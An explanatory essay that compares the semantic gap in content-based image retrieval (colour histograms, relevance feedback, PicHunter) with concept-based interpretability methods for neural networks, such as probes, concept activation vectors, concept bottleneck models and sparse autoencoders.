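# What the semantic gap in image retrieval teaches concept-based interpretability

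## What was the semantic gap, and what corresponds to it inside a neural network?

Content-based image retrieval searches a collection of pictures using what a computer can calculate from the pictures themselves, without relying on captions or tags. It became a busy research field in the 1990s, when digital cameras and the web made far more images available than anyone could label by hand. The systems of that decade could find pictures with similar colours or textures, but users mostly wanted pictures of particular things, and a picture with similar colours often showed something else. Researchers came to call this mismatch the semantic gap.

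Concept-based interpretability is a younger field that studies neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. Researchers look for human concepts in those numbers, such as stripes in a photograph of a zebra or a bone spur in a knee x-ray, so that people can check what a network relies on. Like image retrieval researchers, they try to get from computed quantities to meanings. The two fields are worth comparing because retrieval researchers spent some twenty years on their version of the problem and left a detailed record of what went wrong.

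### Searching by example

The usual way to search without words was query by example, in which the user supplies a picture and the system returns the pictures most like it. The system first reduces every image in the collection to a low-level feature, which is a number or vector computed from the pixels. The most popular feature was the colour histogram. To compute it, the system divides the range of possible colours into bins, say 64, and counts how many pixels fall into each. The 64 counts represent the image as a point in a 64-dimensional space. The system converts the query picture in the same way and returns the images whose points are nearest to it.

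There are several ways to measure the distance between two histograms. One early measure, histogram intersection, takes the smaller of the two counts in each bin and adds these up; the larger the total, the more alike the images. If slightly different lighting moves a red coat's pixels from one bin into a neighbouring one, the coat counts as a complete mismatch, and researchers proposed various refinements to reduce this effect.

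Scoring a retrieval system requires someone to judge which images are relevant to each query. Precision is the share of the returned images that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant images that the system returned. If a collection holds 20 photographs of lighthouses and a search returns ten images, six of which show lighthouses, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.3. Neither number depends on the order of the results, so later work relied on mean average precision, which does. The average precision for one query is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each relevant image, counting zero for any relevant image that never appears. If a query has three relevant images, average precision is about 0.72 when they appear at ranks 1, 3 and 6, and about 0.38 when they appear at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all queries, or over all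 concepts, and lies between 0 and 1.

Even these measures were less reliable for pictures than for text. Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (2000) pointed out that people agree fairly well on whether a document is relevant to a query, in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, a review of 200 works that became the field's standard reference. A picture without words around it can be interpreted in more ways, so judgements of its relevance vary more.

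### The semantic gap and the sensory gap

Smeulders and colleagues blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on a failure to recognise the semantic gap. They defined it as a "lack of coincidence" between what a program can extract from an image and what that image means to a particular person at a particular moment. The gap therefore depends on the situation as well as on the feature and the user. A colour histogram that helps a designer find a blue background may be useless to the same designer looking for a boat an hour later.

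The semantic gap is distinct from the sensory gap, which lies between an object in the world and the description a program derives from a recording of it. The sensory gap arises because the light changes, the camera moves, and other things block the view. Two different solid objects can even produce the same flat image. A system could in principle overcome all of that and recover exactly which surfaces were in front of the lens, yet still have no information about why anyone would want the picture.

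The width of either gap depends on the collection. In a narrow domain, appearance has "limited and predictable variability in all relevant aspects". Smeulders and colleagues gave as examples lithographs photographed from the front under white light and faces photographed from the front against a plain background. In a broad domain, the variation is unlimited, even among images with the same meaning. The broadest collection they knew of was the internet. The gap between features and meanings is smaller in a narrow domain because someone who knows the domain can build that knowledge into the features.

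The effect of the semantic gap also depends on the kind of search. Visual similarity can be enough to find another photograph of the same object, but finding any picture of a chair requires the system to group things that may look nothing alike. The reviewers thought the gap hurt browsing with no fixed aim the most, because people grasp a picture's meaning immediately and expect the computer to do the same.

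The reviewers objected that labelling every picture by hand, the obvious solution, was expensive and that no set of labels covered everything people might later ask for.

### Where the meaning went

A histogram discards much of the information in an image. There are 2 to the power of 9, or 512, possible three-by-three images in which every pixel is either dark or light. A histogram records only how many of the nine pixels are dark, from zero to nine, so there are only 10 possible histograms. A plus sign and a diagonal cross both have five dark pixels, so they share a histogram with each other and with 124 other patterns. No distance measure computed from histograms can tell these patterns apart.

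Larger images make this far worse. Images of 100 by 100 pixels in two shades have only 10,001 possible histograms, but the number of possible images has 3,011 digits. In *Limitations of Content-based Image Retrieval* (2008), the pattern-recognition researcher Theo Pavlidis wrote that, in general, A pixels with L levels per pixel allow L to the power of A images but fewer than A to the power of L histograms. He compared converting images to features with hashing, in which a program files items under short codes, and unrelated items collide when they receive the same code.

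Losing information cannot be the whole problem, though, because the label "dog" also maps an enormous number of different images to one value, and it discards much more than a histogram does. The important difference is that the label groups images of dogs, while the histogram groups images with the same colours, whatever they show.

Pavlidis came to the subject after the family dog died in 2005. The family wanted every picture of it from a collection of several thousand, very few of them labelled, and no available tool could find them. In a small test, Pavlidis later compared a photograph of the dog, a brightened copy, and an unrelated picture. With one set of features, the brightened copy was at distance 25 from the original and 0 from the unrelated picture. With another set, the distances were 42 and 23. With either set, a search starting from the brightened copy would have ranked the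 unrelated picture above the original.

The example mixes the two gaps. A change of brightness belongs to the sensory gap, and better engineering could deal with it. Pavlidis reported that SIFT, which matches distinctive local points rather than overall colour, found the brightened copy but not other photographs of the same dog in a different pose. Three hand-picked images also cannot show how often such failures happen.

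Pavlidis also wrote a search program that used eight features and gave it a picture of the dog. In a collection of seven images, the top five results looked impressive. With 307 images, a house in winter appeared among the dogs, and with 1,049 the results were even worse. When the collection left out the images used to develop the program but contained other photographs of the same dog, the program found none of them. Pavlidis offered this as an illustration rather than a proof, which seems right because he tested only one program on one dog, but the mechanism is general. In a small collection, few images fall in the same region of feature space. As the collection grows, more images of other things fall in that region too.

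Smeulders and colleagues reviewed experiments that gave rough estimates of how many images simple features could distinguish. Under reasonable conditions, a 64-bin histogram could tell apart about 25,000 images. A joint histogram over several simple features could handle 250,000, meaning that a second shot of the same scene appeared among the ten best results 80 percent of the time. However, finding the same scene again depends on how the images look and requires very little understanding of what they mean.

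Conversely, images with the same meaning could have very different features. Pavlidis took six photographs and applied histogram equalisation, a standard operation that spreads out the colour values until the histogram is nearly flat. The six histograms changed drastically and became much alike, but each photograph still clearly showed what it had before. Pavlidis concluded that histograms have nothing to do with what images mean.

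Smeulders and colleagues described the semantic gap using the probability P(z | F) that an image has interpretation z given that its feature vector is F. If the feature vector determined the interpretation, this probability would be 1 for one interpretation and 0 for the rest. If it carried no information about the interpretation, the probability would equal P(z), the overall frequency of that interpretation, whatever the value of F. Most features fall in between, making some interpretations more likely without determining which is correct. They noted that a system may be able to find sunsets by searching for a large orange disc near the middle of the picture, but that lamps vary too much in design for a similar method to work.

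Figures from Hare, Lewis and colleagues (2006), in *Mind the Gap*, bear this out. They trained a system on 4,500 photographs with keywords, gave it nothing but 64-bin colour histograms as visual evidence, and searched 500 further photographs by keyword. For "snow", precision was 0.54 at a recall of 0.48. For "sun" it was 0.52 at a recall of 0.70. For "bear" it was 0.11 at a recall of 0.59. Colour evidently says something about snow and very little about bears. (The collection was an easy one, as Hare and colleagues acknowledged, so these numbers flatter the histogram.)

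Whether a weak feature is good enough therefore depends on what else is in the collection. Pavlidis illustrated this with a text search engine that keeps only the first three letters of each word. In a folder of articles about food, searching for "app" would find the apples. On the web, it would also return applications, apparitions and apparel. A developer who tested only on the folder would miss this problem. The following year, Pavlidis's *A Hidden Obstacle to Image Retrieval* (2009) gave another reason why narrow applications succeed. They often compare images that are very similar, and computed similarity agrees best with human judgments for such images.

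### From pixels to meaning in five levels

Hare and colleagues divided the gap between pixels and meaning into smaller gaps between five levels. The lowest level is the raw image. The second is descriptors, their word for feature vectors such as histograms and texture statistics. The third is objects, meaning typical combinations of descriptors that belong to one thing but have no name yet. The fourth is labels, the names of the objects. The highest level, which they called full semantics, covers how the objects relate to each other, what is happening, what the scene suggests to a viewer, and its place in the wider world.

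Their example was a photograph of a wolf. At the level of labels, the description is "wolf", "snow" and "road". At the top level, it is a wolf on a road, with snow at the roadside, in Yosemite National Park in California on a certain date in January 2004. Some of that description, such as the date, is not in the pixels, so no improvement in image analysis could supply it without information from outside the picture.

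Hare and colleagues then split the semantic gap into a lower gap, between descriptors and labels, and an upper gap, between labels and full semantics. A program might correctly label the people and buildings in a photograph and still miss that it shows a demonstration, with police facing students. They also allowed for rare cases in which neither gap causes trouble. For example, a robot that picks parts off a conveyor belt only has to identify each part, because the task involves no further meaning.

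They observed that most of the work on closing the gap automatically went into the lower half, while people who search for pictures tend to phrase their requests in terms of the upper half. They acknowledged that the scheme is a simplification, since objects have parts with names of their own, and a label can be as general as "mountain" or as specific as "Mount Everest". The scheme is still more useful than the single gap for a comparison with neural networks, because it lets us identify which level a method starts from and which it reaches.

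### What researchers look for inside a network

A neural network processes its input in layers, and a layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for a given input. We can cut the network at any layer and write it as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the layers up to the cut, h is the rest, and g(x) is the activation. As with a histogram, the image is now represented by a vector, but training, not an engineer, determined what the numbers measure.

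Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described this difficulty in terms familiar from image retrieval. They wrote that most machine-learning models operate on quantities, such as pixel values, that do not correspond to concepts people easily understand, and that a network's internal values can seem incomprehensible. They represented the machine's state and human concepts as two vector spaces, and defined an interpretation as a function from the first to the second. Such a function might not explain everything in the machine's space, they noted, and would certainly not cover every human concept.

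The simplest tool for building such a function is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property of the input. Many probes are linear, meaning they only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. If a linear probe can predict from a layer's activations alone whether a photograph contains a dog, that layer holds the information in a form that is easy to extract. A high score may mean that the probe has found the concept or only something that tends to occur with it, and telling these apart was a difficult problem for retrieval systems too. Kim and colleagues credited Alain and Bengio (2016), among others, with showing that simple linear classifiers can find meaningful directions in a network.

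A concept activation vector turns this into a direction in activation space. To find one for "striped", Kim and colleagues collect images of striped things and a set of random images. In some of their experiments, they use as few as 30 striped images from a search engine. They run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side. *FastCAV* (2025) computes these vectors faster but keeps this definition. It also keeps the interpretation that a network has not sufficiently learned a concept if the two groups don't separate well.

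Kim and colleagues then use the vector to test whether the concept matters to the network's answer. They move the activation of a zebra photograph a tiny step in the striped direction and check whether the network's score for "zebra" rises. The score they report for the concept is the share of zebra photographs for which it does. Because a random set of images also produces a vector, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores are not consistent across these runs.

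Concept bottleneck models instead build the concepts into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave one layer exactly one unit per named concept and trained each unit to predict its concept. The final answer depends on the input only through these predictions. For knee x-rays, they used ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to predict one of 200 species. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that value and see how the predicted severity changes.

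The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had slightly lower error than an ordinary network. On the birds, the best one got the species wrong 19.9 percent of the time, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. The concepts were also harder to recover from a network that had not been trained on them. Linear probes on the ordinary bird network got 9.3 percent of the attributes wrong, about three times the rate of the bottleneck models.

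The bird photographs came with 312 attributes, which an annotator had judged separately for each picture, also noting whether the relevant part of the bird was visible. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that researchers generally use a version with only 112 of these attributes, each decided by majority vote within the species, so every photograph of a species has identical labels. A bird may be labelled as having black wings in a picture where its wings are out of sight. The label then describes the species rather than the image, and a model that predicts it correctly may have recognised the species first.

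All of these methods need someone to name the concepts beforehand. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this is a restriction when the relevant visual cues are tangled together, peculiar to one dataset, or not known in advance. Sparse autoencoders don't need names in advance. They address the problem that one unit in a network often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has numbers, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that it will respond to one recognisable thing, unlike many of the original units. According to *ESSI* (2026), which presents a method for searching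 among the latents of a vision model, researchers have moved from applying sparse autoencoders to a single block of a language model to applying them to Anthropic's Claude.

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders and two earlier techniques for extracting concepts without labels as solutions to the same dictionary-learning task under different constraints. None of these methods names the concepts it finds. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, a 2024 survey by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, points out that a person still has to inspect whatever such methods find and decide what to call it, and that some of it may be hard to interpret.

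### The same levels, applied to a network

The table extends Hare and colleagues' levels for images to the tools of interpretability. The right-hand column is an inference from the definitions above and does not come from either literature.

| Level | In image retrieval | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | Pixels | The input |
| Descriptors | Colour histograms, texture statistics | Activations |
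| Objects, still unnamed | Typical combinations of descriptors | Latents of a sparse autoencoder |
| Labels | "Wolf", "snow", "road" | Outputs of probes and concept bottleneck models; the concept behind a concept activation vector; names that people give to latents |
| Full semantics | What is going on in the picture, and what it means to the searcher | What the concept does in the network's processing, and what that means to the person asking |

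The lower gap carries over to neural networks quite well. Probes, concept activation vectors and concept bottleneck models are all meant to map a vector of numbers to a label, as retrieval researchers did when they trained a system to attach the word "snow" to a histogram. The formula P(z | F) also describes a probe if F is the activation. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is much like a histogram collision, since different inputs produce the same value and we can't tell from the value alone which one was present.

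A colour histogram discards the arrangement of the pixels, which cannot be recovered from the histogram alone. An activation is often a vector of thousands of numbers, and the information a user wants may still be intact but spread over many units. The difficulty would then be finding it, which should temper any pessimism that the retrieval record suggests. How far an activation is from a label also depends on the layer it comes from, because the last layers of an image classifier have already largely separated dogs from landscapes.

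It is harder to say what corresponds to the upper gap in a neural network. In retrieval, getting from "people, buildings" to "demonstration" depended on relations, context and the searcher's interests. These matter in interpretability too, but so does whether the network uses a concept that it represents. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) therefore separates the problem of translating activations into concepts from that of measuring how much a concept affects the prediction. Kim and colleagues' zebra test addresses the second problem, which retrieval didn't have because a photograph doesn't use what it depicts. Concept bottleneck models are meant to remove this problem by making the prediction pass through named concepts. But critics cited by Lee and colleagues have found that the concept units can also carry information other than the concepts they stand for.

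The word "concept" also causes confusion. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that researchers have defined it in very different ways, and they quote one definition that ranges from colours through objects to ideas. That range covers nearly all of Hare and colleagues' scale from the descriptors up. A method that reliably finds "red" and one that reliably finds "demonstration" would both count as finding concepts, though retrieval researchers could do something like the first in the 1990s.

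### Documented links and analogies

The clearest documented connection between the two fields is attribute-based recognition, in which a computer vision system first predicts describable properties of a thing and then identifies the thing from those properties alone. Koh and colleagues name two examples from 2009 as earlier versions of the concept bottleneck model, one by Kumar and colleagues for recognising faces and one by Lampert and colleagues for identifying animals. The approach was attractive because properties learned from some things help to identify others. A system that has learned "striped" and "hoofed" from other animals can learn to recognise zebras from fewer zebra photographs.

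Neural networks trained directly from pixels to answers soon overtook these systems in accuracy, and the idea survived mainly where examples were scarce. Koh and colleagues presented their work as a return to it. They also list a 2018 system by Bucher and colleagues that used a concept bottleneck for content-based image retrieval, so the two lines of research have overlapped at least once. They compare their method with designing features by hand. Both require someone to specify what should come between the input and the answer, but a concept bottleneck model learns to compute it from examples, whereas an engineer designing a low-level feature had to write the function.

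Knowledge representation, the branch of AI that writes down concepts and their relations in formal terms, is another, less direct link between image retrieval and interpretability. Hare and colleagues turned to it in 2006, hoping to close the upper gap, and Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability should borrow from it.

The two fields also resemble each other in method, whether or not anyone intended it. Kim and colleagues checked their concept activation vectors by using them to sort pictures. They took a vector for "CEO", ranked images of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with it, and got pinstripes at the top. This is image retrieval, and only the vector space is new. The method starts from a group of example pictures, contrasts them with others, and ranks a collection by similarity. Smeulders and colleagues had described this form of query in 2000 and thought it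 more promising than querying with a single example.

Concept-based interpretability may follow the same procedure as image retrieval without getting the same results. Pavlidis's eight features looked good on seven images and failed on a thousand, but those features were crude, whereas a network's activations are not. Koh and colleagues used two fairly narrow collections, one of knees and one of birds, so the retrieval literature suggests that their results should be harder to reproduce on a broader range of images. That prediction rests on analogy, as does every other lesson that retrieval might offer about probes, concept vectors or latents, until somebody tests it on a network.

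## Could users teach a system what they meant by marking its results?

The semantic gap depends on what one person wants at one moment, so an obvious remedy was to ask that person. Relevance feedback revises a search using the results a user marks as relevant or irrelevant. Researchers developed it for text documents in the 1960s and brought it into image retrieval in the early and mid-1990s. Zhou and Huang (2003) explained in *Relevance feedback in image retrieval* why it seemed to suit pictures. Pictures are more ambiguous than words, so the system needs more help, and people can judge a picture almost instantly, while a document takes time to read.

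*Relevance Feedback* (Rui, Huang and colleagues, 1998) describes a typical session. The user submits a photograph of a glacier, and the first results include several buildings. The user marks the pictures of ice and water, and the next round contains many more of them. The user doesn't need to know that the system compares colour and texture, or how much weight each should get.

### What a mark can change

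Smeulders and colleagues described the state of a search as a "query space" with four parts: the images still under consideration, the features, the similarity function that compares them, and a set of labels for what the user is after, such as "relevant" and "not relevant". The semantic gap prevents the system from labeling images with certainty, so ideally each image gets a probability for each label. A session starts from a neutral query space, which includes every image and weights all features equally. Each round of the user's marks then produces a new query space.

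Feedback can change any of the four parts. Some systems narrowed the set of images by showing one picture from each group of similar ones and keeping only the group the user picked. Others changed the similarity function by giving some features more weight, and some updated the labels by raising or lowering each image's probability of being relevant. Systems usually kept the features fixed because this made searching much faster. One exception was a system that chose a better detail to match after the user corrected the outline it had drawn around an object. Smeulders and colleagues noted that existing methods updated only one part at a time and saw no inherent reason for this.

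The classic method came from text retrieval and bears the name of Joseph Rocchio. It moves the query towards the relevant examples and away from the irrelevant ones:

q′ = αq + βr − γn

Here q is the old query vector, r is the mean of the vectors the user marked relevant, and n is the mean of those marked irrelevant. The constants α, β and γ are their respective weights. Suppose a query scores 0.4 on colour and 0.6 on texture, the relevant images average 0.5 and 0.42, and the irrelevant ones average 0.6 and 0.8. With α = 0.5, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, the new query scores 0.425 on colour and 0.415 on texture. The colour score has barely changed, but the texture score has moved just past the relevant images' average.

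Rui and colleagues changed the weights instead. A component of a feature is probably part of what the user wants if the relevant images have similar values on it, and probably isn't if their values are scattered. They therefore set each component's weight to one divided by its standard deviation among the relevant images. They first rescaled every component by its mean and spread over the whole collection, because a narrow range among the relevant images is weak evidence if every image falls within it.

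Suppose three relevant images score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on colour, and 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44 on texture. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.02, so texture gets 15 times the weight of colour. (Smeulders and colleagues described a version that divides by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The ratio would then be 225.)

The three examples are decent evidence that texture is the more consistent feature, but very weak evidence of how much more consistent it is. If the two features varied equally among all the images the user would call relevant, samples of three would produce a ratio of at least 15, in one direction or the other, only about 0.9 percent of the time. But a 95 percent confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 2.4 to 94. Both figures assume that the features are independent and normally distributed.

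The problem gets worse with more features. If 100 independent features all varied equally among the relevant images, the one that happened to look most consistent across three examples would typically get ten times the weight of the median feature.

Zhou and Huang recommended a standard correction, which moves each estimated variance part of the way towards the average variance. In the example above, moving a tenth of the way reduces the ratio of the weights from 15 to about 4. The fewer the examples, the further the estimates should move. They also warned against weighting features separately when they are related. If two relevant images have the values (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two features vary equally and get the same weight, although the pattern may be that the two values match.

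### Guessing which picture the user has in mind

PicHunter, a search program from the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, used each click as evidence about which picture the user was looking for. In *Target Testing and the PicHunter Bayesian Multimedia Retrieval System*, Cox, Miller and colleagues (1996) complained that researchers usually demonstrated their systems with a few good-looking results, which made the systems impossible to compare. Their alternative was to give people a randomly chosen picture and count how many screens of images they needed to find it.

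Each screen showed four images. The user clicked on the one most like the target, or on none or several, and got four more. PicHunter kept a probability for every image in the collection, and all of them started equal. After each response, it multiplied each image's probability by the chance that the user would have responded in that way if that image were the target:

P(image i is the target | responses) ∝ P(i) × P(response 1 | i) × P(response 2 | i) × …

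If a user's response is three times as likely when image A is the target as when image B is, the ratio of A's probability to B's triples. Three such responses multiply that ratio by 27.

This requires a model of how people choose. Cox and colleagues used 18 simple features, including the image's width and height, the percentage of pixels in each of 11 colour ranges, and the number of edge points. They assumed that a person picks an image by comparing it with the target on a single feature, and they fitted the importance of each feature to people's actual choices. They also kept the model from giving any choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1, since one careless click could otherwise have eliminated the target permanently.

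The test of PicHunter used 4,522 stock photographs. One of its authors found the target in all 20 searches, half of which took fewer than 22 screens. A systems programmer who hadn't worked on PicHunter found 19 of 24, with a median of 65 screens. Eight secretaries found six targets in 11 searches between them. Successful searches took the author and the programmer about 55 screens on average, whereas going through the collection at random would take about 565. So the method worked, but it worked best for the author, whose choices were likely to match the model most closely.

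One secretary looking for a flamingo chose images with curves like that of the bird's neck. None of the 18 features measured curvature, and the search failed. Her choices gave the program good information about what she wanted, but the program had no way to record it.

Cox and colleagues also noticed that PicHunter could seem to understand meaning. After a user picked one image of an aircraft in the sky, the next three screens showed only aircraft in the sky. This looked like success in a demonstration, but they pointed out that it was a fault in a search for a specific image. A user looking for an eagle in the sky would probably have made the same choices, and would then have had to go through many aircraft to reach it.

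### Asking about the doubtful cases

The original PicHunter always displayed the images it considered most probable. These tend to resemble each other, so the user's response to them may add little information. *The Bayesian image retrieval system, PicHunter* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2000) describes a later version that instead displayed the images expected to shorten the rest of the search the most. Machine learning researchers call this active learning, where the program selects which examples get labeled.

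Tong and Chang (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning for Image Retrieval*, applied the idea to searching for a category. They represented each image by 144 numbers describing colour and texture. They then used a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest possible margin between the relevant and irrelevant examples. With only a few examples, many boundaries are consistent with the user's marks. Labelling an image close to the current boundary rules out roughly half of them, whichever label the user gives. After a first round of random images, the program therefore showed the user the 20 images nearest the boundary in each round. At the end, it returned the images furthest from the boundary on the relevant side.

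Tong and Chang's largest collection had 1,920 images in 15 categories. They made it deliberately confusing, for example by adding colourful fabrics and food to interfere with searches for flowers. After three rounds, 80 percent of the top 20 results belonged to the right category, and after five rounds 94 percent did. Two older methods, one of which moved the query point much as Rocchio's formula does, never reached 65 percent. Accuracy fell as collections included more categories. After five rounds, 99 percent of the top 70 results were correct with four categories, 84 percent with ten, and 76 percent with fifteen.

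These are impressive results for such simple features, but five rounds of 20 means marking 100 images, or about 5 percent of the collection, when each category contained only 100 to 150 images. The program also needed one relevant image to start from, so someone without one had to find it another way.

### Why the gap stayed open

Zhou and Huang reported that users typically marked fewer than 20 images per round, while there were dozens to hundreds of features, or more. They thought support vector machines in particular could give unstable or meaningless results with so few examples, unless the user could be persuaded to mark more.

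Irrelevant examples caused further trouble because, unlike relevant ones, they don't necessarily have anything in common. As Zhou and Huang put it, "each negative example is negative in its own way". If a user searching for horses marks a car and a sunset as irrelevant, the program learns little about how horses differ from sheep. Most classifiers nevertheless treat the two sets of examples as equally representative. Zhou and Huang proposed a method that looks for a combination of features in which the relevant images cluster together and the irrelevant ones only have to lie outside that cluster. Other researchers used random images from the collection as irrelevant examples, accepting that a few would be relevant.

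Users weren't consistent either. It is hard to judge which of two pictures is closer to a third, and harder to do so in a way that agrees with the program's features. Zhou and Huang therefore thought that any model of the user had to be probabilistic.

Most of the large experiments avoided these difficulties by simulating the user. Tong and Chang assumed that what a user wanted was one of the categories in the collection, so their simulated user never hesitated, made a mistake or wanted anything that fell between two categories. Rui and colleagues chose a set of weights in advance and treated the results those weights produced as the best achievable. They then measured how closely feedback could approach those results, starting from equal weights. Most of the improvement came in the first round. However, a perfect score would only have shown that feedback had found the best weights for the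 existing features. It couldn't have revealed a flamingo problem, because the experiment defined the target using features the system already had.

They also had people from computer vision, art, library science and industry compare their system with one that used fixed weights. All rated the new system much higher. This is better evidence that feedback helped real users, though a preference between two systems doesn't show how often either found what people wanted.

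The flamingo search points to a limit that more marking could not overcome. Feedback can stretch the feature space and draw better boundaries in it, but it can't separate images with identical feature vectors, like the plus sign and the diagonal cross that share a histogram. In practice, the vectors may differ slightly, and a program with enough examples could exploit the difference, but users were never going to supply that many.

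Better information about the images did help. Cox, Papathomas and colleagues (1997), in *Hidden annotation in content based image retrieval*, gave PicHunter semantic labels for the images, which users never saw, and search times fell by 28 to 32 percent. The users' marks were evidently more useful when the program could connect them with something closer to meaning. Zhou and Huang likewise concluded that the gap was often so wide that meaningful results depended on keywords, where they existed.

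### Did anyone use it?

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from text search. Excite, a major web search engine of the 1990s, had a link labelled "More Like This" next to each result. Spink, Jansen and Ozmultu analysed one day of its log, from March 1997, in *Use of query reformulation and relevance feedback by Excite users*. Only 804 of 18,113 sessions, about 4 percent, included relevance feedback, although giving it took a single click.

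Excite eventually dropped the feature because so few people used it. *Relevance feedback on the web* (2008) reports that it improved the results about two thirds of the time for those who did. It also suggests that most people want to finish a search in one step and that the idea is hard to explain to them. Feedback mainly helps to find more of the relevant documents, it notes, while people searching the web rarely need more than a few. According to the textbook *Modern Information Retrieval*, feedback usually needs many judgements to work well, so the one-click version was easier to use but gave the system less to learn from.

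Some of this may not apply to pictures, which are quicker to judge. A designer choosing a photograph may also want to see many candidates, and feedback that finds more of them would then help. Still, a method that needs 100 marks is far from practical if only one session in 25 produces a single click.

Search engines could avoid asking users to mark results by treating ordinary clicks as feedback. In 2002, Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, tuned a search engine to the clicks of a small group of users. After a couple of hundred training examples, it gave them better results than Google did. In 2005, Joachims and colleagues found that clicks were informative but biased, because people tend to trust whatever appears at the top. Clicks worked better as comparisons: if someone skips the first result and clicks on the second, the second probably looked more relevant.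 PicHunter had used the same kind of judgement, but collecting it from clicks took no extra effort from the user. These were also experiments on text, and the documents already contained words that a ranking method could use.

### Choosing examples for a concept vector

Training a concept activation vector resembles a single round of relevance feedback, with pictures of the concept as the relevant examples and random pictures as the irrelevant ones. Researchers sometimes compute a concept's direction as the mean activation of its examples minus that of the other examples, which is exactly Rocchio's formula with α = 0 and β = γ = 1.

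Concept-based interpretability also has a shortage of examples. Thirty pictures of a concept are very few when a layer's activation can have thousands of numbers. With so many dimensions, a large number of boundaries will perfectly separate these pictures from the others, and the examples alone don't determine which one to use. A poor choice may do less harm than it did in image retrieval, because activations are much better features than colour histograms.

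Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random pictures, which guards against chance patterns in those pictures but not against a problem in the pictures of the concept. If all 30 pictures of striped things show animals, every run compares striped animals with random pictures, and the results can agree perfectly even though the vector partly represents animals. One possible remedy, taken from active learning, is to find and label examples near the boundary, such as striped shirts and plain horses.

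The negative examples also help to define the concept. A vector trained on stripes against random photographs may point towards patterned surfaces in general, while one trained on stripes against dots has to represent whatever distinguishes the two patterns. Kim and colleagues allowed for such relative comparisons, and neither vector is correct for all purposes. A researcher who reports a result about "stripes" should therefore say what the stripes were compared with, just as a "relevant" mark in a retrieval system only made sense alongside the images the user had passed over.

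### Correcting a concept bottleneck model

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can correct the machine in words rather than by example. Call the part of the model that predicts the concepts g, and the part that predicts the answer from them f. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the answer from the true concept labels. Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on g's predictions, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

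error in the answer + λ × total error in the concepts

where a larger λ makes the model try harder to get the concepts right. With λ at zero, nothing ties the units to their names, and the result is an ordinary network.

A person corrects the model by replacing a predicted value with the right one and running f again. In Koh and colleagues' experiment on knee x-rays, correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error in predicted severity from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger gain than two marks could achieve in an image search. But the corrections came from labels already in the dataset, so the user in this experiment was also simulated. A radiologist at work would take time, would sometimes be wrong, and would first have to notice which concept needed correcting.

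Relevance feedback and concept correction also differ in what they change. A correction changes a label for one x-ray but not the model, so the model can make the same mistake with the next patient. Users can also correct only the concepts that the model has. A list of 112 bird attributes would not have helped the secretary looking for a flamingo if none of them described the curve of a neck.

Later work found that a correction can fail even when the concept is on the list. Many newer models preserve accuracy by letting some extra information bypass the named concepts. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) tested such models on inputs unlike their training data. The extra information became unreliable on these inputs, and a person could correct only the named concepts, so corrections no longer improved the answer as they should. The paper introduced a model that uses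 the extra information only when the input resembles its training data, which made corrections more effective on both kinds of input.

The simulated corrections for the bird photographs are doubtful for a different reason. The usual labels describe the species rather than the individual picture, so a correction taken from them can give the model information that helps identify the species but that no person could have supplied by looking at the photograph. This is an inference from how the labels were made, but it is a reason to expect smaller gains from real people's corrections than from the dataset's.

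### Letting a program run the experiments

If marking examples is too much work for people, a program can do it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, which uses a vision-language model to investigate units inside other vision networks. MAIA starts with the images that activate a unit most strongly, proposes an explanation, and then generates or edits images to test it. If a unit seems to respond to dogs in hats, MAIA can remove the hat from an image and test whether the activation falls. The researchers found that its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts.

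The procedure is much like active learning, except that MAIA tries to work out what a unit responds to from the unit's responses, whereas an image search program tries to work out a person's concept from the person's answers. A unit gives the same response to the same image every time, and it can be tested on thousands of images. MAIA can also make the images it needs, while a retrieval system could only show what was in its collection. These differences remove much of the difficulty that Zhou and Huang described with scarce examples and inconsistent users.

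MAIA doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Its developers reported that it sometimes looked for confirmation of its first idea or drew conclusions from too few experiments. It also has to put its findings into words, and a unit may respond to something that has no convenient description.

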